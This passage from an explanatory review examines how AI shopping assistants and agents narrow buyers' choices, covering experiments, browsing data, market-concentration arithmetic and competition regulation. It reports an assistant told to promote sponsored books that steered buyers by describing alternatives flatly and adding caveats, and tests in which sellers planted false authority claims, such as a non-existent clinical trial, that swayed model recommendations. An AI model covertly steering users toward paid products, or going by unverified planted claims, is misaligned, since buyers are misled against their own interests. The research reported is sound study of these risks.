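The researchers had also secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the assistant only listed these first, and 61.2% did when it had instructions to promote them. Pushing people towards random books should make the match slightly worse, yet they kept their books about as often. One likely reason is that the assistant worked from the five books closest to each request, one of which was sponsored, so the promoted book was usually a reasonable choice. Steering within a good short list may therefore do the reader little harm. But the dollar test may be too crude to detect a modest difference in fit, and the assistant's praise may have raised the value people put on the book.

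A longer list doesn't guarantee a wider choice, because an assistant can include the right option and still steer the buyer away from it. When Salvi and colleagues' assistant promoted a book, it often described the others flatly or added caveats about them. These two habits were better predictors of the buyer choosing the sponsored book than any form of praise.

Outside experiments, people often look up the product an assistant names, but they look at other products too. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked a consumer panel's conversations with assistants to the same people's visits to twenty large online retailers. The study looked at days when someone opened a product page at a store after an answer had named a specific product there. On 44% of these days, the person viewed a product from that answer. When the researchers substituted a similar answer given to someone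 else, the figure was 1.5%.

These shoppers viewed two or more products in 31.4% of visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. The share of visits with at least two products that the assistant hadn't named stayed the same, so most of the increase probably comes from people viewing the named product alongside one other. They did not appear to compare fewer products once they reached a store, although they may have visited fewer stores. Iannelli and Ai had data on visits but not purchases, and they could not randomly assign people to use an assistant. They also work for Scrunch AI, a vendor in this market.

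### Losses that people don't notice

Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect a missing option, because people can't rate a product they never saw. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people who shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus gave their choices an average of 4.5 out of 5. The study compared them with simulated shoppers, and that comparison can't show whether they would have been happier without Rufus.

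People can also lose money without noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less than a Haiku agent, and the average price was about $20. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. The participants were self-selected, and the experiment tested negotiation, not short lists, but it shows that users' satisfaction is weak evidence of a good result.

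Direct evidence that narrow sets leave people worse off is therefore thin. Allu and Kagan found a loss from chat without a menu, Salvi and colleagues found no measurable loss, and neither study varied how popular the proposed options were. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of narrow sets directly by randomly giving people either an assistant's usual list or one that adds well-matched, lesser-known options, then asking them months later how well their purchase had served them.

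### Agents that take the first offer

An agent that buys by itself can narrow the choice further by stopping early. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this at Microsoft Research in a simulated market with no human participants. Agents acting for customers searched for Mexican restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The customer's gain from an order was

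$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value of a suitable order, $V$, was twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants a meal that costs $11 on average therefore gains $12 by paying $10 for it at a suitable restaurant. If the restaurant lacks the parking the customer asked for, the same payment is a loss of $10.

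Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, still took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third one's 13.3%. For the leading models, the order in which offers arrived mattered much more than the order of the search results. A business in such a market might gain more by replying faster than by cutting its prices.

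Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm when all the businesses are equally good, but it can leave customers worse off when they differ, as they did in the main experiments. There, increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. When the market instead supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. So a set of three can serve the customer very well if it fits the request, and adding 97 more options can do harm.

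Work from 2026 suggests that the habit persists but that training can reduce it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of shopping agents, reports a strong primacy bias, a preference for whatever comes first. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which studies selling agents, an untrained agent pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never learned that another had a budget of $40.11. A trained agent sounded out all three buyers before settling on one, and captured 84.7% of the possible gain from the sale, compared with 1.5% for the untrained agent.

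### Saying more, and asking more models

The easiest remedy is to tell the assistant about the need and the budget. The audits by Malthouse, Monaco and their colleagues show that describing the buyer can change which brands assistants suggest, but not that the new brands fit better. They probably do fit better when the need is real and hard to guess. In Project Deal, the agents worked from interviews of less than ten minutes and could not check back with their owners. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake that a single question would have prevented.

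Asking several models helps only where their answers differ. A second model would probably add nothing for drills, but asking several is more promising for restaurants. In Chen, Weng and Moro's test, more than half of the venues that a typical model never picked from its list were picked by at least one of the other four models. But the test pooled the answers for many different people, so one person would see a far smaller range of venues.

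Reading several lists takes more time, and some of the extra names may be worthless. The same models often made up restaurants when they had no list to choose from, and five models can make up more restaurants than one model can.

### Asking for less popular options

A request for something less famous can fail completely, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro kept proposing popular cities to people who wanted quiet ones. It can also work too well. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, showed older GPT and Claude models the films that a user had watched and asked for ten more. They measured a film's popularity by its number of ratings, $\phi$, and defined bias as

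$$\Delta = \text{average of } \log \phi \text{ over recommended films} - \text{average of } \log \phi \text{ over watched films}$$

A score of zero means the recommended films are about as popular as the ones the user normally watches. Raising $e$ to the power $\Delta$ turns the score into a ratio. GPT-4's score of 0.392, for example, means a typical recommended film had 1.5 times as many ratings as a typical watched one.

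The last column below shows the share of users whose ten recommendations included at least one film they had watched but the researchers had kept hidden.

| Recommender | Ratings, relative to watched films | Users with a correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, based on similar users | 1.9 times | 41% |
| Conventional, based on similar films | 2.6 times | 28% |
| GPT-4, plain request | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
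| GPT-4, told to match the user's usual popularity | 1.4 times | 6.5% |
| GPT-4, told to recommend niche films | 0.4 times | 0.5% |
| Claude 2.1, plain request | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
| Claude 2.1, told to match the user's usual popularity | 1.2 times | 4.4% |
| Claude 2.1, told to recommend niche films | 0.7 times | 2.0% |

Given a plain request, three of the four language models were less biased towards popular films than either conventional recommender. This conflicts less than it seems with the audits that found a strong tilt, because bias here is measured against each user's own viewing, which already leans heavily towards popular films. A film drawn at random from the catalogue typically had about 2% as many ratings as the films people had watched, so a model could match its users' taste perfectly and still leave out most of the catalogue.

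The language models were also much less accurate. The comparison was uneven, since the conventional methods could learn from thousands of other people's viewing and the language models saw only one person's. Even so, a lower bias score is not enough to make a recommender useful.

Asking for films that matched the user's usual level of popularity reduced the bias a little and usually lowered accuracy somewhat. Asking for niche films overcorrected, and GPT-4 made almost no correct recommendations. The test may be too harsh on niche films, because it counts as a miss any film that the user would have loved but never watched. Films outside the catalogue also count as misses, but they explain little of GPT-4's drop, since the number of invalid titles per ten rose only from 0.9 to 1.5.

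Asking for obscure options is a poor way to get ones that suit the person. In the earlier example, the niche instruction stops the assistant from proposing A but doesn't tell it whether the person would prefer B. Someone who wants an unusual film will probably do better by saying what should be unusual about it.

### Correcting the model from outside

A platform that knows its customers can try to separate what a person likes from what everyone likes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, built a system called NPRec that does this without retraining the language model. First, a language model reads many users' histories and writes short descriptions of taste, which might include "likes slow crime dramas". A separate, smaller model then estimates how well each description $g$ fits a given user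 $u$ and item $i$, where the item has popularity $p$. It makes a second estimate with the user and the item blanked out, so that only popularity remains, and subtracts it:

$$\text{score} = f_g(u, i, p) - \beta\, f_g(\text{blank}, \text{blank}, p)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much of the popularity effect to remove. A description that would fit anyone, as long as the film is famous, loses most of its score. The descriptions with the highest remaining scores go into the prompt, and the language model then chooses.

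In the tests, the model picked from 20 items, two of which the user had chosen, so a random pick would be right 10% of the time. With GPT-3.5, NPRec raised the share of correct first picks from 24% to 36% for films, from 20% to 26% for CDs and from 27% to 31% for books. So a correction for popularity doesn't have to reduce accuracy if it also adds information about the user.

The subtraction itself mattered mostly for films. Without it, the share of the right items that the system found in two picks fell from 35% to 25% for films, but only from 32% to 31% for CDs and from 33% to 31% for books. It is also unclear how far NPRec reduces popularity bias. On all three datasets, its picks were more popular on average than those of two rival methods that retrain the language model, although it covered more of the less popular CDs and books than they did. The comparison leaves out plain prompting,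 so it doesn't show how much less popular NPRec's picks are than the model's ordinary ones.

NPRec needs records of what many users chose and a list that already contains a suitable item. A shop could use it to rank its own stock, but it would not help a general assistant suggest a drill maker that is missing from its candidates.

Keeping a menu beside the chat has the best evidence from real users of any of these remedies. In Allu and Kagan's experiment, people who had filters as well as AI spent less time choosing events than chat users did, and they valued their choices more. A menu shows people what kinds of options exist before they ask for one, but it requires a catalogue, which an assistant that answers from memory doesn't have.

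## Effects on markets and sellers

When an assistant leaves a good drill out of its suggestions, the buyer usually finds another decent one, but the drill's maker loses a sale. The size of the effect on a market depends on how many sales go through assistants and whether different assistants leave out the same makers.

### Several assistants, one market

Suppose five products are equally good, and three assistants each have a third of the buyers. Each assistant sends 60% of its buyers to its favourite product and 10% to each of the other four. If all three have the same favourite, that product gets 60% of sales and the market's HHI is 0.40. If each has a different favourite, each favourite gets about 27% of sales (the average of 60, 10 and 10) and the other two products get 10% each. The HHI is then about 0.23, close to the 0.20 of five equal shares, although each assistant's recommendations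 are just as narrow as in the first case.

The chance that two random buyers bought the same product, which equals the HHI, is 40% if they use the same assistant but only 15% if their assistants have different favourites. A third of all pairs use the same assistant, so

$$\text{HHI} = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.40 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.15 \approx 0.23$$

If there were more assistants, two buyers would be less likely to use the same one. The effect on the market would then depend more on how similar different models' suggestions are, and less on how similar each model's suggestions are from one buyer to the next.

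Real assistants don't have equal numbers of users. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that ChatGPT accounted for 60% of assistant use in a panel of American Chrome users, and Gemini for 20%. If the three assistants in the example had 60, 20 and 20% of buyers and different favourites, the HHI would be 0.26. With shares of 80, 10 and 10%, it would be about 0.32.

Real markets could resemble either version of the example, because the evidence on whether models favour the same products is mixed. All six models in Malthouse and colleagues' audit named the same five drill brands. But agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop often favoured different products, and Codex and Claude Code agreed on only one outside tool in twelve categories.

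Most sales also still happen without an assistant. *AI agents* (2026), by the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), estimates that agents send online shops less than 5% of their traffic, though this could reach 20 to 25% by 2030. If a fifth of buyers followed assistants that all favoured the same product, and the rest bought the five products equally, the HHI would be only 0.21. A narrow set of options also does not always favour the market leader, since chains lost customers in the restaurant simulation.

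### How recommendations could feed on themselves

Even small effects could build up over time. If assistants recommend a particular drill, for example, it will probably sell more, and more buyers will probably review it and discuss it online. Assistants that search the web can read these reviews and discussions straight away, and developers may train later models on them. Those models may then be more likely to recommend the same drill.

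To see how this could compound, suppose each round of the loop raises every maker's market share $s_i$ to the power 1.2 and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{s_i^{1.2}}{\sum_j s_j^{1.2}}$$

This sharpens the distribution as a low temperature does, but it acts on sales and repeats each round. Five rounds have the same effect as one round with an exponent of $1.2^5$, or about 2.5. After the five rounds, shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% become about 59, 29, 10 and 2%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) rises from 0.30 to 0.44.

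The calculation assumes that every sale passes through the loop. If only a fifth of sales do, and the other buyers buy in the same proportions as in the previous round, the shares after five rounds are about 43%, 30%, 19% and 8%.

The loop favours large makers only if the exponent is above 1. At 1, assistants recommend products in proportion to their sales, so market shares stay the same. At 0.8, small makers gain, and five rounds turn the original shares into about 30, 27, 24 and 19%. The exponent is probably above 1 for drills, since the models never named even Craftsman. It may be below 1 for restaurants, where models favoured busy places, but those places' share of recommendations was smaller than their share of visits.

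Economists worried about such loops before language models existed. Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a mathematical model and simulations to study software that recommends products based on past sales and ratings. Such software can't recommend a product with little sales history, even to people who would like it, so popular products can become even more popular.

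They also showed that each person's purchases can become more varied while the market as a whole becomes less so. Suppose ten people each own one album, all different, so the HHI is 0.10. A recommender then leads all ten to buy the same hit, which is new to each of them. Everyone now owns two albums instead of one, but the hit makes up half of all sales and the HHI is about 0.28.

An assistant's recommendation could lead to extra sales, new text about the product and more recommendations from a later model. Researchers have observed several links of this loop separately, but nobody seems to have followed a product around all of it. Iannelli and Ai found that people often view the product an assistant names. In Chu and Hou's tests, an unknown brand was more likely to be chosen when it had more reviews. A restaurant with more Yelp reviews was also more likely to be among a model's picks. The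 evidence that web text affects what a model recalls is mostly correlational, such as the correlation between search interest and prominence.

Model updates can also interrupt the loop. Agents' favourites in the mock shop shifted after an update, and newer Claude models switched from Prisma to Drizzle, a younger tool. If favourites change with each new model, no product has long to build a lead.

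### What browsing data show

A preliminary draft by Gholami and colleagues from February 2026 has some of the best field evidence on whether assistants concentrate people's attention. It uses two sets of American browsing records. The larger set, from the market-research company Comscore, includes 4,394 people who started using an assistant regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. The researchers compared each person's browsing before and after they started with that of people who had not yet started, using the number of visits to email sites to adjust for time online.

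People visited a larger number of different websites each week after they started using an assistant. The increase shrank over the following twelve weeks but did not disappear. Visits to search engines rose briefly, but the estimates for later weeks are too noisy to show whether visits then fell. Gholami and colleagues point out that people may start using an assistant when they have a complicated task, such as planning a trip, that would lead them to visit more websites anyway.

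The other set comes from 308 people who installed software that recorded their browsing in detail from May 2025. Of these, 187 used assistants, but only about 8% of their browsing sessions involved one. Sessions with both an assistant and a search engine covered about two more websites than sessions with only a search engine, after adjusting for the person and session length. Sessions with an assistant alone showed no clear difference.

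Gholami and colleagues also calculated the HHI of the websites people visited within five minutes of a request. For assistant users, it was 0.639 after a request to an assistant and 0.644 after a search. For people who never used assistants, it was 0.674 after a search. Over the whole session, however, the HHI for assistant users was slightly higher after a request to an assistant (0.634) than after a search (0.630). The draft gives no margins of error for these figures. Its abstract describes assistant traffic as no more concentrated than search traffic, which fits the figures better than the introduction's claim that it is less concentrated.

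These figures also probably don't measure market concentration. An HHI of 0.64 would be very high for the web as a whole, so it is presumably an average over many short periods in which one person visited only a few sites. If a hundred people each visited one website, this average would be 1 whether they all chose the same site or a hundred different ones, but the HHI of their combined traffic would be 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. As with Fleder and Hosanagar's albums, the variety each person gets is a poor measure of variety across people.

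Some websites may also lose visitors even as people visit more sites overall. Gholami and colleagues cite earlier work by Padilla and colleagues, also using Comscore data, which found that people used search engines less and made fewer visits to certain kinds of websites after they adopted language models.

Neither result concerns sales, and no field study seems to have measured whether assistants make product markets more concentrated or discourage new companies from entering. The closest evidence on entry comes from software, where new packages appeared much faster after coding agents arrived. But publishing a package costs almost nothing, so this doesn't show that a new drill maker could find customers.

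### Sellers who write for the model

If assistants don't recommend a product, its seller can try to change what they read about it. When Monaco and colleagues rewrote product pages without adding facts, the pages' rankings hardly changed, although some rewritten listings in a mock shop sold much better. Chu and Hou tested the effect of adding new claims, including false ones.

Another test compared a known skincare brand with an invented one that had the same specifications, but added marketing text to the invented brand's description. Without such text, the invented brand won only about 4% of the time.

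Claims of authority worked best, raising the invented brand's win rate to 73%. These were that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial of 120 people, which never took place, had confirmed its effects. Claims that many users liked the product raised the rate to 51%. Claims of limited stock, warnings about skin damage and comparisons with more expensive products had little effect, with win rates of 10 to 13%.

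From their earlier tests, Chu and Hou estimate that the authority claim had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars, a 15.3% lower price or 1.9 times as many reviews. The 0.17 figure is imprecise because the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 59 to 87%. The lower end corresponds to about 0.09 stars, and no rating advantage they tested produced a win rate as high as 87%.

The effect of bolder claims also varied by model. When the text named a Stanford laboratory, a journal and an award, the win rate rose from 69% to 93% with GPT-4o-mini and stayed near 100% with Gemini 3 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 55% to 9%, perhaps because the claims seemed implausible. A seller therefore can't write one text that works best with every assistant.

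In a further experiment, Chu and Hou tested competition between several sellers, again with one known brand and nine invented ones. They varied how many of the invented brands made the authority claim, and the known brand never made it. The table shows the known brand's share of recommendations.

| Invented brands making the claim | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
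| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 29% | 16% | 14% | 19.8% |
| Three | 72% | 22% | 72% | 55.0% |
| Six | 89% | 47% | 91% | 75.4% |
| Nine | 99% | 96% | 85% | 93.8% |

When only one challenger made a false claim, it received about 80% of the recommendations, but when all nine made the claim, together they received about 6%. Chu and Hou explain that when many products make the same claim, it no longer sets any of them apart, so the models go back to recommending the familiar brand.

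This can't be the whole explanation, because by then the known brand was the only one without a clinical trial. If the claim had made each cream more attractive by a fixed amount, the known brand's share would have kept falling, to about 8% with three rivals making the claim and 3% with nine. The claim must have had less effect on the models' choices as it became more common. This may be because the published template has only one wording of the claim, and it is implausible that nine creams all passed a trial with 120 people. Repeating the experiment with a different, plausible claim for each brand would test this.

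The result only partly fits Chu and Hou's comparison to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if nobody had. A challenger always did better with the claim than without it, and the first to make it had an advantage until the others did the same. But the challengers got no recommendations when nobody made the claim and about 0.7% each when everybody did. They would be worse off only if making the claim cost more than those few extra sales were worth, for instance because a regulator fined them.

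Chu and Hou also warn that sellers who don't optimise may become invisible, because invented brands without the claim received none of 1,414 recommendations in the mixed trials. But these brands had also received none before anyone made the claim. A better test would use several known brands that all received some recommendations before anyone made the claim.

The experiment shows a problem for honest sellers. If assistants can't check claims, a company that pays for a real trial gains no more than a company that makes one up, and the real trial loses its value once competitors copy the claim. Chu and Hou suggest that platforms verify such claims, which would also help buyers.

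Marketing text has no effect if the assistant never reads it. In a small test, Chu and Hou had a simple search tool pick five of the ten products by how closely their descriptions matched the request. The authority claim barely changed the tool's ranking. The tool usually left out the known brand, whose description matched the request less closely. When the tool passed all ten products to the assistant, the earlier results returned. A claim can therefore make the assistant more likely to choose a product without making the search tool more likely to include it, although commercial search systems are much more complex.

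### Assistants as gatekeepers

Competition authorities worry more about companies that could use narrow lists to their own advantage than about the lists themselves. France's Autorité de la concurrence estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together have more than 84% of the market for AI agents. It warns that whoever controls which offers an agent shows, and how many, can steer demand. An assistant's owner might favour its own services, or advertising and partnerships might influence the answers. Online shops would also lose data on customer behaviour if people bought through an agent instead of visiting the shop.

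The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) discusses a similar risk in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less well. The CMA also sees possible benefits, including lower prices and openings for new businesses, and opposes sweeping regulation.

In November 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concluded in *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on context. It left the implications of agents for future research. In later work, the OECD noted that companies have repeatedly overtaken one another in model performance, but it expects the risks to competition from concentrated computing power, data and skills to intensify.

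The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that a British business is already responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In one of the CMA's examples, a service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals should tell customers how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

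A duty to state what share of the market a service covers would address the problem of narrow sets most directly, because it would tell buyers that other options exist. The duty is easy to apply to a comparison service with a fixed list of suppliers. But an assistant that answers from memory hasn't searched any defined part of the market, so its provider could hardly state what share it covered. The provider could still disclose that the assistant looked nothing up, and whether any seller had paid.

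The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed in June, also obliges Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features such as AI Overviews. Google may not favour a website because it advertises with Google, and must generally judge its own content by the same criteria as other companies'. It can depart from this last rule for up to six months while it tests a new feature. According to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*, Google has six months to implement the requirement, which means until December 2026.

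The requirement covers AI features within Google's search service. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that a related CMA requirement treats the separate Gemini assistant as a product outside general search. The same drill recommendation could therefore fall under the ranking rules in AI Overviews but not in Gemini. Fair ranking doesn't guarantee variety. A system that always put the product with the most reviews first would apply the same criterion to everyone and still favour popular brands.

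European law has a similar gap. The Digital Markets Act restricts what large "gatekeeper" platforms can do, including how they treat competitors. After its first review of the Act, in April 2026, the European Commission decided it was too early to amend it. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the Commission will apply the Act to AI built into services already covered, or AI that fits an existing category such as virtual assistants. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, points out that a company can't become a gatekeeper just because it offers an AI service outside those categories.

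The EU's Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT more directly. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that it had 159 million monthly users in the EU, compared with the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks", and has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will expect this assessment to cover which sellers ChatGPT recommends.

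Authorities also want people to be able to switch assistants easily. In June 2025, the CMA (2025) proposed screens where people choose their search service, possibly including AI assistants. The Autorité de la concurrence wants users to be able to take their data to another agent, and notes that the European Commission has ordered interim measures to restore competing assistants' free access to WhatsApp. Such measures could stop one company from dominating the market for assistants, but they would do less to help a drill maker that assistants overlook if every assistant names the same brands.
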